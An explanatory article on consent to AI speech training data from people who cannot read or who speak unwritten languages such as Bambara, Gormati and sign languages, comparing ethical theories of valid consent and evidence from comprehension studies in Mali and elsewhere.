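# Consent to AI training data from people with low literacy or an unwritten language

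## What does a person agree to when their speech becomes training data?

Consent to AI training data is the permission people give before a developer uses their speech, images or writing to build an AI system. Training data are the examples a computer uses to adjust an AI model's parameters, the many numbers inside it, until the model does its task reasonably well. A contributor is anyone whose speech, images or text are included in the training data. The standard in research ethics is informed consent, which means that a capable person gives permission freely, after being told what they are agreeing to and understanding it. In practice, most researchers ask contributors to read an information sheet on paper or on a screen, then sign it or click a button.

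Many people cannot use such a sheet. On UNESCO's latest count, 739 million young people and adults lacked basic literacy in 2024, two-thirds of them women, according to *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, a summary from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. The share of adults who can read rose from 81% in 2000 to 88% in 2024, but SCOPE's *Learning*, a page from UNESCO's Global Education Monitoring Report, explains that the surveys behind these numbers test whether somebody can read a simple sentence. Reading a contract or a formal letter is harder, and few international surveys measure it. The number of people who could not work through a consent form must therefore be well above 739 million.

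Other people read well enough, but not in the language they speak at home, because that language is unwritten, meaning it has no written form or none that most of its speakers use. *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal, 2025) reports that roughly 3,000 of more than 7,000 languages have an established writing system. It adds that for most of the African languages among those 3,000, hardly anyone reads or writes the script.

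### The path of one recording

Awa, an invented speaker, grows millet in a village near Bougouni in southern Mali. She speaks Bambara and never learned to read. What happens to her recording is mostly based on a real project, which Diarra, Coulibaly and colleagues at the Malian laboratory RobotsMali describe in *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025). They gathered 612 hours of Bambara from 512 people in the capital, Bamako, and in towns and villages up to 300 kilometres away.

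A facilitator with a phone app asks Awa a spoken question about farming and records her answer. The recording is saved on the phone and, soon after, in the project's storage. If Awa changes her mind that evening, the facilitator can delete the file, leaving no trace of it.

The next step is transcription. Software cuts the recording into pieces averaging about two seconds and drops the silences. An existing speech recognition model, a program that turns speech into text, drafts a transcript of each piece, and a person listens and corrects the draft. In their cost study, Diarra and colleagues found that ten transcribers working at home, one of them in Equatorial Guinea, needed 36 hours of labour for each hour of Bambara. Professionals working in English usually need three to six. The project still holds the recording, though strangers have now listened to it. It can still delete Awa's pieces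 if it kept track of which ones are hers, but deleting them would not undo any training already done on them. Partway through, the RobotsMali team retrained its model on 98 hours of corrected transcripts and used the improved version to draft the rest. If Awa's answer was in those 98 hours, it had shaped a model before anyone outside the project could download the recording.

The team put 423 hours of segmented speech on Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets and models, and made the original recordings available through Google's cloud storage with anonymised details about the speakers. Everyone who downloads the files has a copy of Awa's voice, and the project can delete only its own. Two sign language projects have told their contributors about this limit. The researchers in *JSL-DC* (2026), a Japanese Sign Language dataset, will remove a person's videos from their own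 servers at any time but explained that they cannot make third parties delete what they have downloaded. The information sheet in *SIGMA-ASL* (2026) allows deletion only until the day of public release.

*WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson et al., 2026) describes a collection of African speech that Google Research built with five African partner organisations. The partners own the data, but Google's Hugging Face page offers it to everyone under CC BY 4.0, a licence that lets anyone copy, adapt and sell the material as long as they credit the source. The partners therefore cannot recall copies that others have made under the licence.

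Copies of a dataset are then used to make other datasets and models. RobotsMali released an earlier corpus in 2022, containing 30 hours of narration by griots (West African hereditary storytellers). Other datasets derived from it followed, as did the first openly released Bambara speech recognition models, one of them by a developer identified on Hugging Face only by a username. If a griot had withdrawn consent in 2024, RobotsMali could have removed the recordings from its own files but could only have asked others to do the same.

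During training, the model guesses the text of a clip, and a program compares the guess with the human transcript and adjusts the model's parameters to make the next guess slightly better. The RobotsMali team did this with 167,816 clips, and the share of words its best model got wrong fell from about 46% to about 29% on the team's own test. A model can also learn a language's sound patterns from untranscribed audio, and the WAXAL release contains about 11,760 hours of it. Anyone who has the trained model also has the effect of Awa's recording, spread across millions of parameters. Deleting the audio file doesn't change those parameters, and removing one person's influence from them is a hard technical problem.

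The last step is putting the trained model into a product. An earlier version of RobotsMali's smallest model already runs in a reading tutor app that works offline on cheap phones, so a copy stays on each phone until its owner removes it. The collectors had this use in mind, but a bank's telephone line or a system for searching intercepted calls could use an openly licensed model just as easily. Speech can also become training data when nobody planned this at the time of recording. In *Kunnafonidilaw ka Cadeau*, Diarra, Kamaté and colleagues (2025) compiled a speech recognition dataset from 160 hours of Malian radio archives, in which the speakers had been addressing listeners.

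### The five parts of consent

Research ethics divides informed consent into five parts, which can help us judge whether Awa's yes covers all this. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) lists them as voluntariness, capacity, disclosure, understanding and decision. The paper is about medicine, so the parts need some adapting to fit AI training data.

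Consent is voluntary when the person decides without coercion or persuasion. For Awa, this depends on whether she could send the facilitator away without losing anything. That depends on who brought him to the village, what he pays, and who else is sitting in the courtyard.

Capacity is the ability to make the decision, which depends on being able to understand the information. Awa runs a farm and has capacity. Her inability to read doesn't change that, though a hurried researcher can easily mistake it for a lack of capacity.

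Disclosure means telling Awa the nature and purpose of the work, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. Speech data differ most from a drug trial here, because a doctor can describe the whole trial, while the facilitator can describe the recording, transcription and release but can only guess at what happens afterward. The WAXAL partners collected speech between January 2021 and March 2024, and one of the three models that Google then trained on it, Gemma 3n, came out in 2025, so nobody could have told the early speakers about it. To be honest with Awa, the facilitator would have to tell her that the collectors do not know who will use her voice or for what, and that after a certain day they cannot get it back.

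In the definition Tam and colleagues use, understanding requires Awa not only to hear the information but also to appreciate how it applies to her own situation. Researchers who measure understanding usually call it comprehension. Awa might follow every sentence about "a computer that learns Bambara" and still not realize that a stranger in another country could play her answer aloud.

The decision is the person's choice to agree or refuse. A signature records that choice, but without one, somebody has to create a record. If an app asks the facilitator to tick a box on Awa's behalf, the record shows only his judgment that she agreed.

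*Building Representative Corpora from Illiterate Communities* (Hirmer, Leonard and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to adapt all this to language data. The researchers came from Oxford, Cambridge and Rural Senses, a company that collects data in rural areas. They advise asking for consent aloud, in familiar words, and recording the answer on audio or video, since villagers may be suspicious of a document to sign. They point out that it is useless to tell people without electricity that their data will be stored on a password-protected computer. Researchers usually handle withdrawal by phone or email, but the paper recommends giving people a local phone number and a named contact nearby. This advice is sensible, but it rests on the researchers' fieldwork, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa, and on literature from other fields. They did not test whether people who heard such a script understood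 it. They also recommend reusing speech from earlier research where possible, while warning that reuse raises ethical concerns. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with their own rule that consent should guard against uses nobody agreed to.

### Not reading, not writing, not being able to refuse

Awa cannot read, hardly anyone writes her language, and she may have little power to say no. Each of these difficulties sometimes occurs without the others, but discussions of consent tend to treat them as one. Hirmer and colleagues, for example, citing the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, list illiteracy, low social and economic status and cultural difference together as reasons why consent in poor countries may not be legitimate.

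According to SCOPE, one in ten adults in France is not functionally literate, even though French is a widely written language. A French adult who struggles with a form may be under no pressure to sign it.

A Banjara farming community in Jalgaon district, western India, speaks Gormati, a language without a script of its own. *Cultivating Spoken Language Technologies for Unwritten Languages* (Reitmaier, Raju and colleagues, 2024) reports that younger people there mostly read and write Hindi and Marathi, while many elders read neither. A grandson could read a consent form in Marathi that his grandmother could not, and neither could have one in Gormati. Still, the community seemed able to refuse. Nobody was interested when the researchers proposed a searchable spoken diary, and speech contributions tailed off until the team cut its target from 30 hours to the 3 hours 43 minutes it had.

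Among Deaf signers, too, having an unwritten language is separate from having low literacy. Sign languages have no written form in common use, so a Deaf person's first language is typically unwritten however well that person reads. Deaf researchers were at the core of the *JSL-DC* team, for example, and their paper is in English. Many other signers do have difficulty reading. *A qualitative exploration of trial-related terminology*, a study with users of British Sign Language, notes that most people deaf from birth or early childhood have below-average literacy in the written language around them. They also miss much of what hearing people learn by overhearing, so the vocabulary of a consent form may be entirely new to them. In *Sexual and reproductive health needs assessment with deaf people in Ghana*, the researchers used consent forms in English, a second language for many Deaf people,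 and many participants had trouble understanding them. *Experiences of deaf women and girls in accessing maternal health rights* reports that a Ugandan researcher put the consent materials into sign language, which raised serious concerns during ethical review that the consent should be in writing.

A project can remove Awa's name from her recording, although her accent will still hint at where she comes from. Signers also give up images of their faces and movements, which carry the language itself. *SignDATA* (2026) describes how hard it is to separate the content of sign language videos from biometric data, the bodily features that identify a person.

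Unequal power can also limit consent for people who can read the terms. Suppose an employer adds a clause to a call-centre agent's contract that allows it to train a voice model on her calls. She has a degree and can read the whole clause, which is in a language that has been printed for centuries. But if she would lose her job by refusing, being able to read it does not help her much.

These cases need different solutions. Reading the form aloud would help the French adult. An unwritten language has no text to read from, so each facilitator improvises, and Awa and her neighbour may hear different things. A recorded explanation would give them both the same wording, and Reitmaier and colleagues made one with one of their Banjara hosts. Neither measure would help the call-centre agent.

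### Why collectors want the recordings

Speech technology serves few of the world's languages. In late 2025 the RobotsMali team wrote that no open speech recognition model existed for the vast majority of Africa's 2,000 or more languages. Meta had just released a system, described in *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), that covers over 1,600 languages worldwide. It gave many African languages some speech recognition for the first time, but for many of the system's languages Meta had under 50 hours of transcribed speech. Reitmaier and colleagues note that 304 of India's 424 living indigenous languages have no digital support.

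Training on more speech measurably improves speech recognition. Diack and colleagues tested three models on 19 African languages before and after training on WAXAL. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a model gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words actually spoken. The rate fell from 123% (more errors than words spoken) to 51% for OpenAI's Whisper, and from 98% to 43% for Gemma 3n. These are large gains, but the models still make roughly one error for every two words spoken, so a facilitator who promises Awa a phone that understands her is promising too much.

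Until recently, most of this speech came from people who could read. The cheapest way to build a speech dataset is to have volunteers read prepared sentences aloud, because the transcript already exists. Hirmer and colleagues objected in 2021 that the usual methods of gathering language data depend on literacy and internet access, and so miss large populations, many of them rural and poor. Collectors have since found methods that don't require reading. WAXAL's speakers described pictures, and Meta's collectors read the questions aloud to some participants. These methods solve the sampling problem but make consent harder to obtain, because they bring in people who can't use a written consent form.

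Avoiding these communities can also harm them. Hirmer and colleagues argue that people missing from the data are left out of decisions about how systems work and then lose the benefits. In the Banjara community, typing was a main barrier to using a phone, and those who could not read Hindi had to ask younger relatives to contact someone or look something up. A phone that understood spoken Gormati would let them do this in private. *Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for African Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a review of the field, found that most projects still rely on text-based models that marginalise oral traditions. If every careful collector avoided villages like Awa's because consent there is difficult, her neighbours would continue to miss the benefits without having been asked whether they wanted to take part.

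Still, although excluding Bambara harms its speakers in general, Awa herself bears the risks of being recorded. One voice among 512 makes almost no difference to how well the model works, and she can use the finished app whether or not she took part. So the strong case for collecting Bambara speech doesn't oblige her to agree. (Whether Bambara speakers should also decide collectively is a separate question, one that Indigenous peoples in particular have pressed.) Diack and colleagues come close to merging the community's interests with the individual's when they discuss the 103 people who recorded studio speech for building synthetic voices. They weigh these speakers' rights against the benefit to the community and conclude that "enabling technology outweighs unforeseen risks". That may well be true for most of the 103, but the risks are to the speakers' own voices, and informed consent exists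 so that speakers can weigh those risks and benefits themselves.

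## Does valid consent require understanding, and of what?

Suppose the facilitator does his job reasonably well and tells Awa in Bambara that the phone will keep her voice, that other people will hear it, that she is free to say no, and that her answer will help computers learn Bambara. She says yes, but she has never heard of a trained model, and nothing he said would have given her the idea of one. Does her yes permit the project to train on the recording?

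Philosophers call consent valid when it waives a right, so that an act that would otherwise have wronged the person no longer does. Someone can act on invalid consent without being to blame. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich 2018) discusses a woman who mishears a neighbour's request to borrow her lawn blower as a request for her lawn mower, and agrees. The neighbour does nothing wrong by borrowing the blower. But if he had asked to keep it, she would have cause to ask for it back, because her consent would have been invalid. Similarly, a facilitator who had every reason to think Awa understood him is not to blame if she didn't, but the project would then have reason to remove her clips from the corpus while it still can.

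### Consent as authorisation

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) distinguishes two senses of consent. In the first, consent is an autonomous authorisation, a person's own decision to permit something. In the second, it is whatever an institution's rules count as consent. A mature fifteen-year-old can authorise an operation and still be too young to consent under the hospital's rules, and an adult can satisfy the rules by signing a page she did not understand. When a facilitator ticks a box for Awa, the tick establishes consent only in the institutional sense.

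In their encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent*, Beauchamp and Faden (1995) require that a person intentionally authorise the act "with substantial understanding and in substantial absence of control by others". Merely going along with a proposal is not enough. They set the standard at substantial understanding because requiring complete understanding would make consent impossible, and accepting any signature would make it worthless. The person has to understand the material information, meaning the facts a reasonable person needs to choose among the alternatives.

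By that test, Awa does not need an explanation of parameters, since nobody needs one to choose. She does need to know that strangers may copy the recording, and that software may keep what it learned from her voice after the project deletes the file. Someone who expects to be able to change her mind later could well decide differently if she knew this. Awa knows neither fact, so she has not authorised the training.

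The difficulty is in deciding what information is "material". Doctors know from long experience what patients worry about before surgery, but hardly anyone knows what a millet farmer would want to know about a speech corpus. The facilitator therefore has to guess, probably based on his own worries.

### Understanding as an aim

The main codes of research ethics set a demanding standard for understanding. In *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, Millum and Bromwich (2021) call it the standard view that consent is valid only if the person understands everything the researcher has a duty to disclose. One set of international guidelines lists 26 items to disclose, with nine more for particular settings. Yet when Tam and colleagues pooled three decades of trials, they found that only between half and three-quarters of participants understood any given item. If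 the standard view were right, a great deal of medical research would lack valid consent, but hardly anyone has called for it to stop.

In *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (*The Lancet*, 2003), Gopal Sreenivasan argues that requiring comprehension for valid consent confuses an ethical aspiration with a minimum standard and puts the whole responsibility for comprehension on the investigators.

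Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, sets out Sreenivasan's 2003 argument. Enforcing comprehension would endanger valuable research, so requiring it needs a weighty justification. The natural justification is that people who understand a trial can protect their own interests. But if an ethics committee has approved a trial, it is past the first phase of testing, and its expected benefits to the participant outweigh its risks to her, then joining is already in her medical interest. Her confusion about the risks leaves her no worse protected. Sreenivasan concludes that her consent is valid, provided she knows what consenting means and has a basic description of what will happen to her.

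Bromwich replies that almost no trials meet the description, since even a trial comparing two standard treatments adds blood draws and scans done only to collect data. Sreenivasan also can't extend the argument to all low-risk research, because it worked only where the participant's interests were already safe.

This reply counts against applying the argument to speech data, because being recorded brings Awa no benefit she would not get anyway. The risks to her are probably small, but nothing offsets them except perhaps payment, which raises problems of its own.

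Sreenivasan has a newer argument that does not depend on benefit. In *Waiver or Understanding*, a seminar at the University of Oxford, he points out that people may decline to hear some or all of a disclosure and still join a trial. A volunteer who wants to help science may fear that the details would scare her off. Others care about different things than ethics boards do. In a survey about consent to storing samples for research, 95% of ethics board members but only 58% of prospective subjects rated the right to withdraw highly. People who decline to hear a disclosure will almost certainly not understand it. So either people have no right to decline, or understanding the disclosure is not a condition of valid consent.

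That is a good argument against requiring people to understand every item on a list, but it gives a data collector less justification than it may seem to. Awa can decline an explanation only if she knows there is something to explain, and Sreenivasan is willing to grant that declining may itself require some understanding. If a facilitator skips the part about models because Awa looks bored, Awa has not waived that explanation.

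### Consent against a background of duties

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill begin with the duties people have before anyone asks for consent. Others may not cut into a person's body, confine her or intrude on her privacy. When she consents, she lifts one of these prohibitions in a limited way and leaves the others in place. They deny that consent can ever be fully specific or explicit, or that more specific consent is always ethically better.

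The book chapter *How to rethink informed consent* criticises the habit of picturing information as flowing from one person to another, like water through a pipe, because this leaves out the act of communicating. On that picture, a facilitator who reads Awa an accurate paragraph about machine learning has given her the information, even if she understood none of it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, Manson and O'Neill's approach supports a modest standard of understanding. If consent procedures exist to deter abuse and restore trust, people need not grasp every risk, as long as they can easily get the information when they suspect something is wrong. Awa might then give valid consent without understanding what a model is, provided nobody deceived her and she could find out more later. She would need a person to ask, since a web page would be no use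 to her.

The encyclopedia also records the objection that preventing abuse can't explain why a doctor should try again when a patient misunderstands a serious risk after an excellent explanation. Nobody has deceived or abused the patient in that case.

Training data raises a further difficulty, because there is no broad agreement on whether training a speech recogniser on an honestly obtained recording of Awa would wrong her if she hadn't permitted it. Patients and surgeons, by contrast, broadly agree on what a surgeon may not do, so both know what stays forbidden after the patient says yes. Most people would likewise agree that nobody may record Awa in secret or impersonate her. If training without her permission would not wrong her, the project needs no permission for that step, and her ignorance of models doesn't matter. If it would, she has to know that she is giving up a protection.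 A theory of consent as waiver can't settle this, because it takes the protections as given.

### Telling and understanding as separate duties

In their 2021 paper, Millum and Bromwich use two cases to separate what a researcher must disclose from what a participant must understand. A drug has four risks, A, B, C and D. In the first case, the researcher knows only of A and B, mentions both, and adds that there may be unknown risks. In the second, she also knows of C but says exactly the same thing. The participant understands the same things in both cases, yet his consent seems valid in the first and invalid in the second. The difference must therefore lie in what the researcher did, since she took control of his decision by withholding C.

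From this they derive a duty of disclosure. The person asking must share what she knows if she has reason to think it relevant to the decision and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. She fails in this duty if she explains the risks in English to somebody who speaks only Spanish, or in jargon that most people predictably won't follow. Where people fear that others use blood for sorcery, a researcher taking a routine sample may have to explain what will and won't happen to it.

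Participants need to understand only that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. They do not need to understand the risks or the purpose, just as a person can lend a car for an hour without asking why the borrower wants it.

Awa clearly meets the first two of these requirements, and the third is the hard one. Millum and Bromwich's 2018 paper has a case close to hers. Vincent agrees to a muscle biopsy when his doctor asks whether she may put a needle in his arm. She means a gun needle, which is much thicker than the hypodermic he has in mind. Whether he has consented depends on how each of them took the word:

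- If Vincent took "needle" to mean any medical needle, he has consented to the gun needle, even though he had never heard of one.
- If he took it to mean a hypodermic and the doctor meant any medical needle, he has consented to a hypodermic only.
- If he took it to mean a hypodermic and she meant the gun needle, he has consented to nothing.

Suppose a facilitator asks Awa for permission to "use your voice to help computers learn Bambara", and she agrees. If she takes this to cover whatever people do with recordings to make machines handle her language, she has permitted training, even though she has no concept of a model. But suppose she thinks people in Bamako will listen to her recording, as they listen to the radio. Then she has permitted listening if the facilitator meant any use at all, but if he meant only training, they haven't agreed on any use.

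On this account, how much detail Awa needs depends on how far the use changes what others may do to her. No one could pick out her contribution to a speech recogniser, but a synthetic voice built from her recordings could say things she never said. The description "help computers learn Bambara" might be barely enough for the recogniser. It would not be enough for the synthetic voice, because she would not know that she was letting a machine speak as her.

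The duty of disclosure covers only what the person asking knows. In a data project, the project is best seen as the one asking, with the facilitator speaking for it, so what its engineers know counts. Otherwise, a facilitator who has no idea what a model is could say very little and still meet the duty. The duty also depends on what the other person would reasonably expect to hear. Awa has no expectations about models, but she surely expects to hear of anything important that the project already knows will happen to her voice, including its release to the public.

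### Simple or complete, but not both

The discussion so far has assumed that the people running a project know what they are asking others to consent to. In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum (2014) argue that this assumption fails with large-scale data, and their examples are ordinary internet users who can read. They describe a "transparency paradox": a privacy notice cannot be both simple and faithful to what happens to the data, because the details that would convey the real effects would confuse even sophisticated users. In *On Notice* (2009), a paper on online advertising, they had already concluded that without meaningful notice even an opt-in system would lack legitimacy.

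Their other argument is that much of the value of large datasets lies in uses nobody foresaw, so no notice given at the start could describe them. Froomkin (2018), in *Big Data*, applies this to informed consent, which at the very least requires the person asking to know what she is asking for. She doesn't know that if her purpose is to find unexpected patterns.

Consent by some people also affects others. Barocas and Nissenbaum describe how the retailer Target studied the purchases of the few customers who joined its baby shower registry, learned which shopping habits go with pregnancy, and looked for them in everyone else. A Bambara speaker who sends the facilitator away will still live with a system built from her neighbours' voices, which is one reason some peoples insist on deciding such matters as a group.

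The transparency paradox is less of a threat to consent if Millum and Bromwich are right about what people must understand. "Anyone may copy this, and we cannot get it back" is simple and true, and Awa doesn't need most of the details it leaves out.

Unforeseen uses are a more serious problem. A patient who consents to a drug whose dangers nobody yet knows still knows what the researcher will do, which is to give him the drug. Only the consequences are uncertain. In Awa's case the acts themselves are unknown, so the drug case doesn't show that Awa can consent to them. Millum and Bromwich allow that one act of consent can waive rights towards many parties, including members of a group whom the person can't identify, so consent isn't invalid merely because the future users are anonymous. But they treat a request like "I would like to do something to your body" as too general.

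A project could ask Awa for broad consent, a single agreement to unspecified future uses, but limit it to a kind of use she can recognise, such as tools that understand spoken Bambara. The licence then has to set the same limit. If the project describes language tools to her but publishes the files under a licence that allows any use, it goes beyond what she agreed to.

### What low literacy adds

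None of these arguments began with people who cannot read. In one survey of American cancer patients that Millum and Bromwich cite, 29% wrongly agreed that the trial treatment had been proven the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. They also note that consent forms look much like the terms and conditions that most people accept without reading. The problem is therefore general, but it is harder to see among literate people. A graduate who clicks "Agree" under twelve pages about data use may understand no more than Awa does, but she leaves a record that looks like consent, so nobody checks whether she understood. Zulfiqar Bhutta, a paediatrician in Karachi, complained in 2004 that in externally funded research in developing countries, effort went into laborious documentation rather than into making sure that people understood.

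Low literacy does make some things worse. The graduate can reread the text or search for the company's name if she becomes suspicious, so she has the access to information that Manson and O'Neill's standard relies on. She probably also has a rough idea, perhaps a poor one, that companies train AI on people's data. That gives her and the company some common ground, which successful communication in Millum and Bromwich's sense depends on. Awa and the facilitator have less of it, and where a language has no established word for a model, they also have to find words for it as they go.

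### The cost of a demanding standard

Any test strict enough to catch Awa's misunderstanding could also keep her out of the dataset. If contributors had to show that they understood model training, those with the least schooling would fail most often, so a rule meant to protect them would exclude them. It would also turn away competent adults who had agreed to contribute, while accepting every refusal, however uninformed.

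People who set standards for understanding can be reluctant to enforce them. Millum and Bromwich describe a panel of experts who agreed on which facts donors to a biobank, a store of samples for future research, must understand to give valid consent. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants had not understood all of these facts, even after review and retesting. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the experts were unwilling to exclude people who had failed to understand them.

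One reply is that collectors often need not choose between a strict test and a lax one, because they can explain better. Katie Mantell reported for the news site SciDev.Net that 80% of participants in a study in Haiti passed a test on a complex consent form after a social worker had explained it in depth with visual props. That was a medical study, and a test on trained models might be harder to pass. Still, the reply rightly makes collectors responsible for explaining well. On Millum and Bromwich's account, a researcher who keeps using methods she knows will fail, when better ones are available, risks taking control of the decision just as if she had withheld the facts.

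Others would require people to understand less overall but more about serious risks. Millum and Bromwich hold that researchers have a separate duty to help people decide well, which grows with the stakes. It may be permissible to enrol a biobank donor who has missed some facts about the biobank, but not a volunteer for an experimental brain implant who paid no attention to the explanation. For speech data, this would mean a brief conversation if the recordings will train a speech recogniser, and a careful check of understanding if they will be used to make a synthetic voice.

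The Stanford encyclopedia describes a third reply, from several recent papers, that a person can still give valid consent if she knows that she understands poorly. The facilitator could tell Awa that part of what happens next is hard to picture, even for him, and that she may refuse for that reason alone. This seems right when the risks are modest, but when they are grave it would let a collector give a warning instead of an explanation.

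Exclusion is a real objection to testing Awa on how the technology works, but a weak objection to requiring that she know what she is letting people do.

### The minimum on each view

Each position yields a different minimum for training data, and the differences concern both what Awa must grasp and what the project must do.

| Position | What Awa must understand | What the project must do |
|---|---|---|
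| Beauchamp and Faden | That she is authorising the use, and every fact a reasonable person would need: strangers can copy the recording, nobody can recall the copies, and software may keep what it learned | Check that she has understood, and leave her recording out if she has not |
| Sreenivasan | That she is free to refuse, and roughly what will happen to her voice | Offer the full explanation, and have independent reviewers confirm that taking part is in her own interest, which recording seldom is |
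| Manson and O'Neill | Which protection she is lifting, and for what | Speak to her honestly in words she can use, keep every other duty to her, and give her somebody to ask later |
| Millum and Bromwich | That she is being asked, how to say yes or no, and the kind of use she is permitting | Tell her everything it knows that could change her mind and that she would expect to hear, including that it does not know all the later uses |

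Under all four, Awa can consent without knowing how training works, but she has not consented if she thinks she is talking to the radio.

Barocas and Nissenbaum would add a condition to be met before anyone asks Awa for consent. In medical research, reviewers ask whether a study is worth its risks before a patient sees a consent form, so the patient's signature is not the only protection. With data, consent has often been the only safeguard, and a company that obtains it may then use the data in almost any way. A project that followed the medical example would have someone other than the collector decide which uses of a voice it may propose to a farmer.

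## How much do participants understand after they have consented?

Under every account of valid consent above, Awa must understand at least that she may refuse and roughly what will happen to her voice. Medical researchers have tested this kind of understanding since about 1980, usually by giving people a short questionnaire after they agree to join a clinical trial. Speech-data projects have no comparable record, so the trials are the best available guide to how much Awa would understand.

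### Thirty years of questionnaires

The review by Tam and colleagues pooled 103 studies of 135 groups of trial participants. It found that 75.8% of participants knew they could withdraw at any time and 74.7% knew that taking part was voluntary. Only 53.3% understood placebo, a dummy treatment used for comparison, and 52.1% understood randomisation, the use of chance to decide who gets which treatment. Two-thirds were aware of the risks, but only 55% could name one.

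The studies differed widely, and the margin of error for randomisation runs from 41% to 63%. Each figure also covers only one item. A participant who knew that she could withdraw may have known nothing about the risks, so the share who understood everything can't be higher than the lowest figure and is probably well below it.

Tam and colleagues found that people with less schooling were less likely to understand withdrawal, placebo and randomisation, or to know that they were in a study. They found no such effect for the purpose, risks, benefits or confidentiality. Participants in low-income countries were less likely to know that they could refuse or leave, and the researchers suggest that some may be afraid to do so because their doctor might disapprove. If such a patient answers that she cannot leave, the answer is marked wrong on the questionnaire, but it may accurately describe her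 situation.

Understanding did not improve over the 30 years, even after the World Health Organization introduced guidelines for good practice in trials. Tam and colleagues offer four possible reasons: people may have reached the limit of what they can understand, trials may have become more complicated, researchers may not have tried hard enough, or the data may be too limited to show an improvement. The first reason is unlikely, because *A multimedia consent tool for research participants in the Gambia* found that participants with little schooling understood more when researchers explained the study differently.

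### Two villages in Mali

The evidence closest to Awa's case comes from her own country and language. In *Problems in comprehension of informed consent in rural and peri-urban Mali*, Krosin, Klitzman and colleagues (2006) tested the understanding of parents who had just enrolled their children in a malaria study. The study compared the drug chloroquine with a placebo, in preparation for a vaccine trial. A researcher explained the study aloud to two to four parents at a time for about 40 minutes, pausing to summarise and take questions. The parents heard every point on the later test at least twice, and gave their consent by thumbprint.

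Within 48 hours, the parents met at the village school in groups of 6 to 14, where an interpreter read out nine multiple-choice questions in Bambara. Many of them could not read, so they answered by marking a picture of a box, moon, smile or star. In one village, a farming community two and a half hours from Bamako, more than 90% of the parents had never attended school. In the other, a suburb of Bamako, 70% could read to some degree.

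| Question | Correct by guessing | Correct in the rural village (usable answers) | Correct in the urban village (85 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided that the child would take part? | 25% | 21% (67) | 85% |
| What does the family receive? | 25% | 28% (65) | 56% |
| When may the child leave? | 25% | 12% (59) | 9% |
| What happens if the child leaves? | 25% | 49% (37) | 42% |
| What is the study for? | 25% | 20% (30) | 28% |
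| Who runs it? | 20% | 43% (65) | 84% |
| How do researchers choose who gets the medicine? | 25% | 62% (29) | 71% |
| What can the medicine do? | 25% | 10% (62) | 6% |
| What causes malaria? | 20% | 63% (78) | 82% |

In the two villages together, 10% of parents knew that they could take their child out at any time, and 7% knew that the medicine might have side effects.

A parent who picked at random among four pictures would be right 25% of the time, so rural parents did no better than chance when 21% of them correctly said that they had decided on the child's participation themselves. Urban parents did much worse than chance on the question about withdrawal. 80% of them chose the same wrong answer, that a child could leave only if the scientists agreed, which shows that they had misunderstood the rule rather than guessed.

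The rural figures are based on few answers. Many parents left questions blank or marked two pictures, so the 20% who knew the purpose of the study were six people out of 30. Krosin and colleagues also excluded anyone who failed a practice question, which removed 22 of 100 parents in the rural village and 15 in the urban one. (Their results section swaps the two numbers, but their table and discussion both report more exclusions in the rural village.) The excluded parents had consented to the malaria study too, so understanding among everyone who consented was probably lower than the reported figures.

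The test itself could also have lowered the scores. People with almost no schooling took it as an exam in a classroom. A different interpreter in each village translated from French into Bambara on the spot. Krosin watched the consent sessions but spoke no Bambara, so he could not judge how good the explanation was. One of the printed answers on withdrawal was "with permission from your husband", although 92% of the rural respondents were men.

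Some wrong answers may not even have been wrong. Asked who had decided on their child's participation, 45% of the rural parents chose the village leaders, more than twice as many as chose themselves. If the chief had approved the study before anybody spoke to the parents, that was a reasonable description of what had happened. (Whether leaders may decide such things is a separate question.)

### Much better scores in the same country

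*The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), a review of 14 studies, includes one with contrary results. Researchers testing malaria vaccines asked 171 adults in the United States, 89 adults in Mali and 700 Malian parents true-or-false questions. The researchers reported in 2010 that 92% of the American answers and 85% of the Malian ones were correct, although 91% of the Malian adults had consented with a fingerprint. They concluded that illiteracy need not prevent valid consent.

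Part of the contrast with Krosin's villages comes from the question format, because someone who guesses on a true-or-false question is right half the time. If a share *k* of people know the answer and the rest guess among *n* options, the share who answer correctly is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. In the vaccine trials, 80% of Malian adults answered the question about randomisation correctly, which implies that about 60% knew the answer. In Krosin's villages, 68% answered correctly from four options, which implies that about 57% knew, so the two results are nearly the same. Correcting for guessing also widens the gap between the countries, from 92% against 85% to 84% against 70%.

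Guesses aren't always split evenly between "true" and "false", because people may agree with whatever an investigator reads out. The Malian adults were right about 96% of the time when the correct answer was "true" and about 69% of the time when it was "false". For the Americans the figures were 92% and 93%. Some of the false statements may simply have been harder, but politeness would produce the same pattern. About half of the Malians accepted the statement that hundreds of people had already had the vaccine and that it was completely safe.

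The results differ most on withdrawal, which 96% of the Malian adults in the vaccine trials understood, compared with 10% of the parents in Krosin's villages. But the vaccine team asked whether a person who changed her mind could withdraw her consent, while Krosin and colleagues asked whether she could do so at any time or only with somebody's permission. A parent who believed that she could leave after asking the scientists would have answered the first question correctly and the second incorrectly. Iseselo and Tarimo (2024), in *Comprehension of informed consent and voluntary participation in registration cohorts*, found a similar belief among 20 women in Dar es Salaam, whom they interviewed a year after the women had joined a group preparing for an HIV vaccine trial. The women said that they could stop whenever they liked, but that they would first have to explain why.

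The vaccine team also tested people under easier conditions. The questionnaire was meant for teaching, so an investigator asked the questions straight after the explanation and corrected mistakes on the spot. Volunteers had to answer everything correctly before they could join, which gave both them and the investigators a reason to reach the right answers. The records also contained errors. On the safety question, investigators had left a wrong answer uncorrected, or replaced a right one with a wrong one, for 143 of the 700 parents.

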